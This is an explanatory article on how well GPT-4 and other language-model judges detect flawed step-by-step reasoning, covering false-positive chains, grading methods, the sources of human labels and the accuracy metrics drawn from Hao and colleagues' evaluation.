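# GPT-4 as a judge of step-by-step reasoning: accuracy against human correct/incorrect labels in mathematics, commonsense and logic

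## What a judge of reasoning is asked to do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps a reasoning chain, or sometimes a trace. A model can write faulty steps and still reach the right final answer, so researchers often use a second language model, called the judge, to check whether the chain is correct. In much of the early work, the judge was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

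Because judges make mistakes, researchers test them on reasoning chains that people have already marked correct or incorrect. The judge evaluates each chain, and the researchers count how often its verdict matches the human label. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using six tasks from mathematics, commonsense and logic. They compared several ways of prompting GPT-4 with one another and with the much cheaper method of checking only the final answer.

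### A right answer from a wrong step

One of the chains that Hao and colleagues print comes from Llama 2 70B, an open model made by Meta. The question concerns Henry, who rides 60 miles on his bike and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 45 − 20 = 25 miles. The model's chain, slightly reworded, runs:

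1. Between the two stops Henry rode 20 + 15 = 35 miles.
2. Without stopping he rode 60 − 35 = 25 miles.
3. The answer is 25.

All the arithmetic here is correct, but step 1 wrongly gives 35 as the distance between the two stops. It is the total distance Henry rode before the first stop and after the second. Step 2 correctly subtracts that distance from 60, but arrives at 25 under the wrong description. A program that rechecked the arithmetic would pass this chain, so a reader has to keep track of what each number stands for to catch the error.

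A chain like Henry's, with a right final answer and a human label of incorrect, is a false-positive chain. Only correctness is at issue here, which is different from faithfulness. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes two senses of faithfulness, and in one of them a chain is faithful if it reports how the model really reached its answer. A model could write a flawless derivation that is unfaithful in this sense because it played no part in the model's choice of answer.

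### Why grade the steps at all

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to score the solutions of another. They counted a training solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, and noted that some of those solutions were false-positive chains, which reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The scoring model ranked 100 attempts at each problem, and the top attempt became the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier list two more uses for scores on steps, as a reward in training and as a guide to search while a model is still working on a problem. In any of these uses, Henry's chain counts as a good one if only its final answer, 25, is checked.

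Hao and colleagues read reasoning chains that Llama 2 70B, now an old model, had written for a set of yes/no questions, and found errors in 39% of those with the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Only two of those 24 errors damaged the argument for the answer. The rest were side remarks, calculation slips that happened not to change the answer, and false starts that the model repaired or dropped.

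The number of false-positive chains depends a good deal on how strict the reader is. Yeadon and colleagues mark a solution as flawed at its first false claim, even if no later step depends on it. Henry's chain fails by that rule, though a lenient teacher might treat step 1 as a badly worded line in a sound calculation. A judge has to match the strictness of whoever made the labels, but its prompt may contain little information about how strict they were.

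A solution can be flawed without containing a false step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or trying cases when the problem called for a derivation. They estimated that these made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from the frontier models they tested. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested nearby candidates and multiplied until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but a mathematician might accept it, because a number has only one prime factorisation and a matching product therefore proves the answer correct. Their percentages are evidence that a right answer can overstate a model's skill, but they are not rates of incorrect chains. A judge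 that looks for false steps could reasonably pass many of the solutions they counted.

### Three ways of grading

In answer-only grading, a chain counts as correct exactly when its final answer matches the reference answer supplied with the dataset. In whole-chain judging, the judge gives one verdict on the complete chain. In step-level judging, the judge assesses each step, and the chain fails if any step fails.

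| Way of grading | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | The final answer and the reference answer | Match or no match |
| Whole-chain | The question and the complete chain | One verdict |
| Step-level | The question and the chain up to the step in question | One verdict per step |

Answer-only grading accepts Henry's chain because its final answer, 25, matches the reference answer. A good whole-chain judge rejects the chain, and a good step-level judge marks step 1 as incorrect.

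Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, wrote prompts for both kinds of judging, which Hao and colleagues then reused. In the whole-chain version, the judge replies with the number of the first mistaken step, or "No" if it finds none. In the step-level version, it sees the chain only up to the current step, without its own earlier verdicts, and answers yes or no. The prompt for AutoRace, the judge that Hao and colleagues built, combines the two kinds. It gives GPT-4 the complete chain and asks for a single verdict, but also tells it to examine every step.

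Neither kind of judge receives the reference answer in these tests. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) uses the term "reference-free" for judging that also does without a human-written chain to compare against. Without the reference answer, the judge's task is harder than answer-only grading in one respect, since the judge may be unable to solve the problem itself. Comparisons between the two are also uneven, because answer-only grading uses information the judge lacks.

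Withholding the reference answer gives a cleaner measure of how well a judge assesses the steps. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the reference answer, told them it was known to be correct, and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. On solutions with a wrong final answer, the share that the judges rejected rose by 30 percentage points on average. On the 24 flawed solutions with a right final answer, it fell by 8 points, with a margin of error that included no change. The reference answer had mostly helped the judges compare final answers, which can be done without a judge.

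### The six tasks

Hao and colleagues took the chains for five of their tasks from earlier collections and labelled those for the remaining task, StrategyQA, themselves.

- GSM8K consists of word problems at grade-school level, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues had people write about 8,500 of them, and Henry's bike trip is one.
- Multistep arithmetic asks for the value of a formula with several operations, as *Critical Thinking* (2025), a paper on how long chains should be, describes it.
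- StrategyQA, from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, consists of yes/no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated. The question in the title calls for two dates and a comparison.
- Cosmos QA, from Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, asks about everyday personal stories where the reader must infer the answer, for instance that a writer who needs help dressing every morning probably has a physical disability.
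- Logical deduction, again following *Critical Thinking*, asks for an object's place in an ordering, given clues about relative positions.
- Word sorting asks for a list of words in alphabetical order.

Even a task as mechanical as word sorting produces false-positive chains. Tyen and colleagues show a chain that sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step drops "hypochlorite" from the list, but the last step still gives all four words in the right order.

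The Cosmos QA chains come from a collection that Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) assembled in *ROSCOE*, and they are explanations that GPT-3 wrote for this task. According to He and colleagues, the story and question become a "situation", a proposed answer becomes a "claim", and the model explains whether the situation supports the claim. The explanation comes after the answer and has no influence on it, so a judge of these chains grades a justification, whereas on GSM8K it grades the working that leads to the answer.

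### Scoring a grader against human labels

Suppose that annotators label 200 chains and a judge then grades the same chains. These counts are invented:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: correct | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Human label: incorrect | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all chains on which the judge agrees with the human label. Here it is (30 + 144) / 200 = 0.87.

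The judge accepts 30 of the 40 chains that humans labeled correct, so its recall on correct chains is 30 / 40 = 0.75. It rejects 144 of the 160 chains that humans labeled incorrect, so its recall on incorrect chains is 144 / 160 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two recalls, (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825.

The same table works for answer-only grading if a matching answer counts as acceptance. The lower left cell then contains exactly the false-positive chains. When a judge does the grading, that cell contains all the flawed chains the judge accepted, including any with a wrong final answer.

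Accuracy is also an average of the two recalls, but a weighted one. If p is the share of chains that humans label correct, then

accuracy = p × (recall on correct chains) + (1 − p) × (recall on incorrect chains).

In the example p is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.90 gives 0.87 again. Accuracy depends mostly on the more common label. A grader that rejected all 200 chains without reading them would have an accuracy of 0.80, close to the judge's 0.87. Its recalls would be 0 and 1, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The imbalance is greater in the logical deduction set, where only 6 of the 300 chains have a human label of correct, so rejecting every chain would be 98% accurate.

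Because of this weighting, a judge's accuracy can also differ between tasks even when its recalls are the same. With recalls of 0.75 and 0.90, its accuracy would be 0.87 on the set above but 0.78 on a set where 80% of the chains were correct.

Neither recall means much without the other. One of the judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested, a DeepSeek model, rejected 94.5% of the physics solutions. It caught 97.2% of the flawed ones, more than any other judge in the group, but accepted only 7.8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

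Balanced accuracy is sensitive to individual verdicts when one label is rare. Small differences on the logical deduction task are not worth interpreting, because the set has only six correct chains and changing the verdict on one of them moves recall on correct chains by 17 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 8.

A judge gets credit under all these measures for rejecting a flawed chain, whatever fault it finds. A judge that objected to step 2 of Henry's chain would score as well as one that objected to step 1. Some researchers also report an exact-location score, the share of chains for which the judge names the first faulty step or correctly says that there is none. Locating the faulty step is much harder than detecting that a chain is flawed. Without a reference answer, the eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested rejected an average of 62% of the 107 flawed physics solutions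 and named the right step in 26%.

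## Where the human labels come from

All of these scores are computed as if the human labels were correct, so they depend partly on who made the labels and how. The labels for the six tasks that Hao and colleagues used came from three projects with different instructions. Golovneva and colleagues collected the labels for GSM8K and Cosmos QA to test ROSCOE, a set of automatic metrics for reasoning chains. He and colleagues call these labelled chains the ROSCOE datasets. Tyen and colleagues supplied the labels for arithmetic, logical deduction and word sorting in a collection named BIG-Bench Mistake. The AutoRace team labelled StrategyQA itself.

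| Task | Source of labels | Model that wrote the chains | Right final answer | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ROSCOE datasets | GPT-3 with a verifier | 110 | 101 | 99 | 51% |
| Multistep arithmetic | BIG-Bench Mistake | PaLM 2 | 45 | 62 | 238 | 21% |
| StrategyQA | AutoRace team | Llama 2 70B | 100 | 71 | 129 | 36% |
| Cosmos QA | ROSCOE datasets | GPT-3 | 82 | 31 | 148 | 17% |
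| Logical deduction | BIG-Bench Mistake | PaLM 2 | 45 | 6 | 294 | 2% |
| Word sorting | BIG-Bench Mistake | PaLM 2 | 45 | 34 | 266 | 11% |

Altogether 305 of the 1,479 chains have a human label of correct, about a fifth.

Hao and colleagues write that five of these datasets come from earlier work, but they name six. One of the six is DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that require counting, adding or sorting. None of their tables has a column for DROP. Golovneva and colleagues did label 210 DROP chains, so the name may be left over from an earlier plan. Hao and colleagues also report 16 fewer Cosmos QA chains than the 195 that Golovneva and colleagues labelled, and don't explain why.

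### Expert scores from one to five

Golovneva and colleagues found that anonymous crowd workers could not label the chains accurately, even at average rates above $30 an hour, so they used five expert annotators, who took about two and a half minutes per chain. The experts saw the question and the model's text, split into steps. They rated the whole chain from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct") on the question "Does the generated response answer the question in a well-justified manner?" Because the scale combines clarity with correctness, it is not obvious how to rate a clear chain with a wrong conclusion.

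The annotators also rated the text's coherency from 1 to 5, based on whether it made sense even if it missed the point of the question. They then answered nine yes/no questions about possible errors, such as a missing step, a contradiction of the source text, faulty logic or a miscalculation.

He and colleagues later measured how closely each fault tracked the overall score. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. The table lists their correlations alongside the number of chains in which the annotators found each fault.

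| Fault | GSM8K: chains with it (of 200) | GSM8K: correlation with overall score | Cosmos QA: chains with it (of 195) | Cosmos QA: correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.73 | 99 | 0.35 |
| Contradiction of the source text | 56 | 0.50 | 44 | 0.07 |
| Faulty logic | 57 | 0.53 | 48 | 0.07 |
| Error of general knowledge | 58 | 0.53 | 18 | 0.05 |
| Redundant information | 13 | 0.10 | 15 | 0.04 |
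| Miscalculation | 7 | 0.06 | 0 | none |

Bad reasoning chains on GSM8K seldom contain arithmetic errors. In one problem, two girls each take a sixth of 24 litres of water, a boy takes 6 litres, and the question is how much is left. The model calculates that each girl takes 4 litres, adds 4 + 6 = 10, and subtracts 10 from 24 to get 14. The arithmetic is correct, but the model leaves out the second girl's share, and the human score was 2.

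A scoring model had also filtered the GSM8K chains before anyone labelled them. They came from the GPT-3 system of Cobbe and colleagues, which generates many attempts at each problem and keeps the one with the highest score. Because even the flawed chains had scored well, their errors may be harder to catch than a random sample of GPT-3's mistakes.

In Cosmos QA, annotators found contradictions of the story in 44 chains and faulty logic in 48, not far below the GSM8K counts, but here both faults correlated only weakly with the overall score. The overall score correlated most strongly with the separate coherency rating, at 0.56. If the binary labels derive from the overall score, a judge that rejects a Cosmos QA chain for contradicting the story is rejecting it for a fault that barely affected the label.

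Golovneva and colleagues describe the annotation without giving a figure for agreement between annotators or saying how many of the five scored each chain. The labels for these two tasks may therefore be very reliable or rest on one person's opinion.

### From a score to a verdict

Hao and colleagues needed a correct/incorrect label for each chain, but the ROSCOE datasets provide a score from 1 to 5 and a set of yes/no marks. They do not state how they converted these ratings into labels. They could have labelled as correct only chains that scored 5, those that scored 4 or 5, or only those without a marked fault.

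The one published precedent for the same data is a side analysis in which He and colleagues counted a score of 5 as positive and scores of 1 to 4 as negative. The Cosmos QA counts suggest that Hao and colleagues were about as strict. Annotators found no missing step in 96 of the 195 chains, so at least 80 of the 179 that Hao and colleagues kept were free of that fault, but only 31 are labelled correct. These counts fit either a cut-off at 5 or a rule that any marked fault makes the chain incorrect.

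The choice of cut-off matters most for chains with middling scores. The prompt that He and colleagues wrote for Cosmos QA includes a worked example about a man who asks whether he needs a legal divorce before he marries someone else. The claim is that he asks because he wants to marry a different person. The model explains that wanting to marry a different person means he is not married to the person he wants to marry, so the answer is yes. The example scores this a 3. The answer is right and nothing in the explanation is clearly false, but it hardly explains anything. This chain would count as correct with a cut-off of 3 but incorrect with a cut-off of 4 or 5.

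The choice of cut-off can change a judge's score even when its verdicts stay the same. Suppose that the 31 Cosmos QA chains labelled correct are those with a human rating of 5, and that 30 (an invented number) of the other 148 have a 4. If a judge accepts these 61 chains and rejects the rest, a cut-off of 5 gives it a recall of 1 on correct chains and 118 / 148 = 0.80 on incorrect chains. A cut-off of 4 gives it a recall of 1 on both.

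On GSM8K the cut-off probably matters less, because a wrong answer to a word problem tends to lower the score sharply. He et al. print the human scores of seven GSM8K chains. The six with a wrong answer all scored 1 or 2, and the one with a right answer scored 5. They chose these chains to illustrate their method, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that few GSM8K chains score near any plausible cut-off.

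Merging scores also hides disagreement. On average across four ROSCOE datasets, the GPT-4 judge that He and colleagues built matched the human score on 52% of chains when all five scores counted separately. Agreement rose to 66% when they merged the same judge and human scores into three classes, and to 80% with two.

### The first mistake, by majority vote

For BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues asked annotators to find the first mistake in each chain. A chain is correct if it has no mistake and incorrect otherwise, so these labels need no conversion. They counted 238 flawed chains for arithmetic, 294 for logical deduction and 266 for word sorting, the same as Hao and colleagues.

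PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the reasoning chains one step at a time. At least three people without special expertise then read each chain, following written guidelines. They marked each step as correct or incorrect and stopped at the first incorrect one. Tyen and colleagues chose this rule so that annotators wouldn't have to decide whether a step is correct if it follows properly from an earlier mistake. A majority vote settled disagreements.

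Agreement was close to perfect. Tyen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed rate of disagreement with the rate that would arise if annotators drew their labels at random in the same overall proportions:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators disagree on 1% of items and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.98. If one label is so common that they would disagree on only 4% by chance, the same 1% gives an alpha of 1 − 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.75. Agreement on a label that nearly every item has therefore raises alpha very little.

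The reported agreement values are 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for arithmetic and 0.996 for logical deduction. A fourth task, which Hao and colleagues did not use, reached 0.998. These values show that the instructions were clear and that the annotators followed them, but they aren't evidence that people agree this well about reasoning in general, because Tyen and colleagues picked tasks where they expected mistakes to be unambiguous.

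Annotators can agree closely and still make the same mistakes. Of the 300 arithmetic chains, 45 have a right final answer but 62 are labelled correct, so in at least 17 chains the annotators found no mistake although the final answer counted as wrong. Tyen and colleagues checked final answers by exact match, which can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. The annotators may also have missed some mistakes. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone which of these happened.

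### Why 85% of the answers are wrong

For each of the three tasks, Tyen and colleagues deliberately sampled 300 PaLM 2 chains so that 255 had wrong answers and 45 had right ones. They were testing whether models can locate mistakes, and human annotation was expensive, so they favored chains with wrong answers, which are much more likely to contain a mistake. They included some chains with right answers because those can contain mistakes too, and because they wanted examples of correct steps near the end of a chain.

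This design was sensible for locating mistakes but is awkward for testing whether a judge can tell good chains from bad. It leaves very few good chains, so a judge that rejects nearly everything looks accurate. A judge is most useful for false-positive chains, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but each task has at most 45 of these because only 45 chains have a right answer. The other flawed chains end in a wrong answer, so a judge could reject many of them by solving the problem itself and comparing results.

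The small number of correct chains also makes estimates of recall on them imprecise. GSM8K has 101 correct chains, so if a judge accepts 75% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. For word sorting, which has 34, the margin at the same acceptance rate is about 15 points.

### StrategyQA, labelled by the judge's developers

Hao and colleagues labelled 200 StrategyQA chains by hand, 100 with a right final answer and 100 with a wrong one. They report no agreement figure, and do not say how many people read each chain or what rules the labellers followed.

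These annotators were also developing one of the judges under test. That does not mean they favoured it, and their standards did not feed directly into its prompt, because GPT-4 wrote the grading criteria. But independent annotators would have been better, particularly on a task with so much room for interpretation.

Of the 100 chains with a right final answer, 39 are labeled incorrect and 61 correct. In total, 71 chains are labeled correct, so the other 10 must have a wrong final answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Hao and colleagues take it as a fact that a chain with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, but these ten labels contradict that.

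The most likely explanation is that the annotators did not always accept the reference answer. Hao and colleagues say that StrategyQA questions are often ambiguous and oversimplified, and that even the dataset's own reference chains sometimes rest on baseless assumptions. If a question can fairly be answered either way, a chain can contain good reasoning for "no" even though the reference answer is "yes".

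### What counts as incorrect

The three groups could label the same chain differently. When asked whether clementine pith is highly sought after, Llama 2 generated the reasoning that it is not highly sought after, so the answer is no. Hao and colleagues list this as a false-positive chain because they consider it uninformative. The ROSCOE annotators would probably also have scored it low, since it offers no justification. It would probably pass under the rule in BIG-Bench Mistake because it has no false step to mark.

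In another of their examples, the question is whether *A Tale of Two Cities* is a parody of the Bible. The model's answer is that it is not, because the novel appeared in 1859, long after the Bible. The dates and the conclusion are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the dates, since a parody has to come after its target. All three groups ought to reject this chain, although a judge that only checked facts would accept it.

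In arithmetic, logical deduction and word sorting, "incorrect" means that some step is wrong. On GSM8K it also covers missing steps, though a solution with a missing step usually contains a wrong one too, because leaving out a necessary calculation tends to produce a wrong number. On StrategyQA and Cosmos QA, it can mean a false statement, a bad inference, an unsupported assumption, or just an explanation with too little detail.

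Lee and Hockenmaier describe the criteria for evaluating reasoning chains as "highly unstandardized" and sort them into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A word-sorting step can be tested almost entirely on validity, since anyone can check whether "credulity" comes before "phone". Judging a commonsense chain involves all four criteria, and careful readers can disagree about how much weight to give each.

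They can also differ on how much a chain has to spell out. A writer who explains why a man is asking about divorce relies on dozens of facts about marriage, and no rule says which of them must be stated. In arithmetic, the calculation mostly determines what to include, because leaving out a needed number usually changes the result.

This problem is worse on Cosmos QA because the explanation comes after the answer, so a gap in it cannot lead the model to a wrong answer the way the missing girl did in the water problem. The annotator has to decide whether the explanation is convincing enough, which is more subjective than checking a calculation. The annotators marked about half of the Cosmos QA chains as having a missing step, and a stricter reader could probably find a missing step in most of the others.

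Disputable labels limit how well any judge can score. Suppose that a share e of the labels are wrong, and that a judge gives the right verdict on a share a of the chains, with its errors unrelated to those in the labels. Then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

If the judge's true accuracy is a = 0.90 and the label error rate is e = 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect judge would reach only 0.90. If the judge often makes the same errors as the annotators, its measured accuracy will be higher than the formula predicts and could even exceed its true accuracy. Nobody has published an estimate of e for the StrategyQA or Cosmos QA labels, so a judge's score of 0.80 on either task could reflect poor judging, poor labels or a difference in standards between the judge and the annotators.

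## Grading by the final answer alone

A program can grade by the final answer alone, without a judge, by finding that answer in the chain of reasoning and comparing it with the reference answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, note that most mathematics benchmarks use this method because it is cheap and automatic. The method cannot grade proofs, which have no single final answer to compare.

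### Finding and matching the answer

Finding the final answer in a model's output can itself go wrong. Tyen and colleagues took whatever followed "the answer is" on the same line as the answer. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, started with the same cue when they collected about 38,000 graded answers from six models. Nearly every model sometimes departed from the expected format, so they looked up the phrases each model used on each dataset and extracted the remaining answers by hand. Otherwise they would have marked some right answers as wrong.

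Then the program has to decide whether the model's answer matches the reference. On GSM8K every answer is a whole number, so comparing the characters is enough. Elsewhere a model may write 0.5 where the reference has 1/2, and comparing characters would mark it wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching "simple but brittle" for this reason, and describes newer systems that also simplify expressions symbolically.

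Answer-only grading can disagree with the human label by accepting a chain that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, or by rejecting a chain whose reasoning is sound but whose final answer is wrong or doesn't match the reference answer.

### Results on the six tasks

Hao and colleagues report that answer-only grading agreed with the human labels on 85% of chains, averaged over the six tasks. They also give the share of right-answer chains that humans labelled incorrect. With these figures and the totals for each task, readers can calculate how many right-answer chains were labelled incorrect and how many wrong-answer chains were labelled correct.

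| Task | Accuracy | Right answer | Of these, flawed | Published flawed share | Wrong answer | Of these, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.94 | 110 | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.94 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 17 |
| StrategyQA | 0.76 | 100 | 39 | 0.39 | 100 | 10 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.67 | 82 | 55 | 0.67 | 97 | 4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.87 | 45 | 39 | 0.87 | 255 | 0 |
| Word sorting | 0.94 | 45 | 15 | 0.33 | 255 | 4 |

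On StrategyQA, humans accepted 61 of the 100 chains with a right answer and rejected 90 of the 100 with a wrong one, so the answer check agrees with them on 61 + 90 = 151 of 200 chains, or 0.76. Its recall is 61 / 71 = 0.86 on the chains humans accepted and 90 / 129 = 0.70 on those they rejected. Hao and colleagues report 0.76 for both recalls, probably because they copied the overall accuracy.

The published share for GSM8K, 16%, also looks like a mistake. It would mean that about 18 of the 110 chains with right answers were flawed. To match the totals, 9 sound chains would then need to have wrong answers, and accuracy would be 173 / 200 = 0.87. The published accuracy of 0.94 and recall of 0.99 on correct chains both fit 10 flawed chains with right answers and one sound chain with a wrong answer, which makes the flawed share 10 / 110 = 0.09.

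Across all six tasks, humans found a flaw in 158 of the 427 chains with a right answer (37%) and no flaw in 36 of the 1,052 chains with a wrong answer (3%). Grading by the final answer alone is therefore reliable for rejecting faulty chains but much less reliable for confirming sound ones.

This is why logical deduction can have an accuracy of 0.87 when 87% of its right answers come from flawed chains. The answer check is correct about all 255 chains with a wrong answer, which make up 85% of the set. Let q be the share of chains with a right answer, f the share of those that are flawed, and s the share of wrong-answer chains that are sound. Then

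accuracy = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × (1 − s).

With q = 0.15, f = 0.87 and s = 0, accuracy is 0.87. If half the chains had right answers (q = 0.5) and f and s stayed the same, accuracy would drop to 0.57. For a model that answers nearly every question correctly, accuracy is close to 1 − f, and almost all of the errors are false-positive chains.

### Sound chains that end in a wrong answer

Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. Each of the 36 chains that annotators judged sound but whose final answer was marked wrong must therefore involve an incorrect reference answer, a failure to extract or match the answer, or a mistake that the annotators missed or excused.

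Bad reference answers are common in some hard question sets. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles that the question does not state. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound. Problems with the reference answer probably also affect the ten StrategyQA chains.

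Arithmetic is more puzzling. A formula has one value, and a computer can calculate it, so the references are unlikely to be wrong. Yet the annotators passed at least 17 chains whose answers count as wrong. (The published recalls fit 18 slightly better, together with one false-positive chain.)

One possible cause is an edit that Tyen and colleagues made to the chains. The worked examples in their arithmetic prompt began with an incorrect step, which PaLM 2 copied into every chain, so they deleted that step before annotation. The deleted step could have led the model to a wrong answer through later steps that looked correct without it. But all 300 chains began with the same step, including the 45 with right answers, and that step could affect the answer only through later steps, which the annotators did see.

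A formatting mismatch seems more likely, because the annotators saw the target answer next to each chain. If a chain had ended in a visibly different number, most annotators would presumably have looked for the mistake. They may have passed these 17 because the number was right and only its format was wrong. This is a guess, but anyone could check it because the chains are public.

Such chains are a risk for AutoRace, whatever the cause. Hao and colleagues collect its examples of faulty reasoning automatically by picking chains with a wrong answer, so a formatting mismatch could put a sound chain among them.

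### Kinds of false-positive chain

Hao and colleagues sort the false-positive chains that AutoRace detected into three types, without counting how many belong to each.

In the first type, the model makes an early mistake but doesn't use the result in later steps, as in their example of Henry's bike trip. In a related case, the error doesn't affect the value the question asks for. Wang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the answer is 3 either way.

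The second type is a chain that has obvious or multiple mistakes but reaches the right answer by luck. The argument about *A Tale of Two Cities* and the Bible is one example. A mathematical example, from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

Chains of the third type, like the one about clementine pith, contain almost no reasoning. Longer chains can be just as empty. Wang and colleagues print a solution by Llama 3.1 70B to a competition problem about pairs of subsets. The solution has seven steps with headings, including "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", but none of the steps contains a formula. It then gives the answer, 245.

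Mang and colleagues classified faults in mathematics more finely. Four annotators examined solutions by a small Qwen model trained only on whether its final answers were right, and the resulting six categories cover 131 faults. The largest category, with 34 faults, consists of operations performed without checking that they are allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, in problems where the check would have succeeded. Many teachers would let that pass. Another 21 faults are "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. Few readers would accept those, so a single false-positive rate can combine faults of very different seriousness.

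### Why yes/no questions produce more of them

Guessing works better when there are few possible answers. Suppose that a share g of a model's chains are sound and always give the right answer, while the rest land at random on one of k possible answers. The share of right answers that come from flawed chains is then

(1 − g) / (1 − g + k × g).

Suppose half the chains are sound and always reach the right answer, while the flawed ones pick an answer at random. Among chains with the right final answer, the fraction that are flawed is then 1/3 for a yes/no question, 1/5 for a question with four options, and about 1/1000 for a question whose answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

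StrategyQA roughly fits this picture. In Hao and colleagues' runs, Llama 2 70B answered 76% of the questions correctly. (The answer check's accuracy is also 76%, by coincidence.) If the labelled chains are typical, flawed chains with right answers make up 0.76 × 0.39 = 0.30 of the model's output, and flawed chains with wrong answers make up 0.24 × 0.90 = 0.22. A flawed chain would then give the right answer about 58% of the time, slightly better than chance.

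Under the formula, the false-positive share also depends on how often the model reasons well. If only 5% of chains are sound and there are five possible answers, 79% of the right answers come from flawed chains. This may be why logical deduction has such a high false-positive share. PaLM 2 almost never produced a sound chain for it, and an object in a short ordering has only a few possible positions.

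Another reason is that a yes/no answer may depend on very little of the chain. When Hao and colleagues used a search method that made Llama 2 ask and answer its own sub-questions, the chains for StrategyQA became more detailed and contained more factual errors, but the errors often didn't change the answer. The method didn't cause this issue on math word problems, where a wrong number usually makes the final answer wrong.

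Multiple-choice questions give a model more ways to reach the right answer with wrong reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), which compares question formats, describes three. The model can guess, sometimes writing "True" or "False" before giving any reasoning. It can make a small calculation error and still choose the right option because that option is the closest. And when the correct option is "Something else", it can choose that option because its wrong result matches none of the listed values. On true/false questions, right guesses with wrong reasoning accounted for about 96% of the faulty outputs from Gemma, a Google model. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a medical model, reports that the model could also reach the correct letter on medical exams through completely illogical reasoning.

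However, the number of possible answers is only part of the explanation. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 55% of right answers on GSM8K, which has numeric answers, and 51% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. If guessing were the main cause, the share on GSM8K should have been much lower. But language models graded the reasoning by a strict standard. Each step scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a chain counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8, so one wrong step out of four was enough. Human readers found flaws in only 9% of the right-answer GSM8K chains that Hao and colleagues used. Those chains came from a different model and had been filtered, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Advani's judges marked many sound chains as flawed.

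Word sorting is a better counterexample, because humans made the labels. A list of ten words has more than three million possible orders, so a model will rarely sort it correctly by luck. Yet a third of the right answers followed a flawed chain. The model can presumably sort short lists without relying on the steps it writes, so it recovers when a step drops a word.

Mang and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut in competition mathematics. They made their Qwen model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems where the model had produced a miracle step, the figure was 83%, against 63% for problems with other kinds of false-positive chain. They think the model had probably memorised many of the answers during training. The experiment shows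 that the model often had some way to reach the answer other than the reasoning it wrote down, but this need not have been memorisation, since a good estimate could also put the right number among as many as 64 attempts.

### Measurements in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first careful measurements, using GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They had people check 200 solutions with right final answers from each of ten systems. A solution failed if it contained a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. PaLM 540B, the best earlier system with a measured rate, failed on 14.0% of its right answers, and the best system they trained failed on 3.4%.

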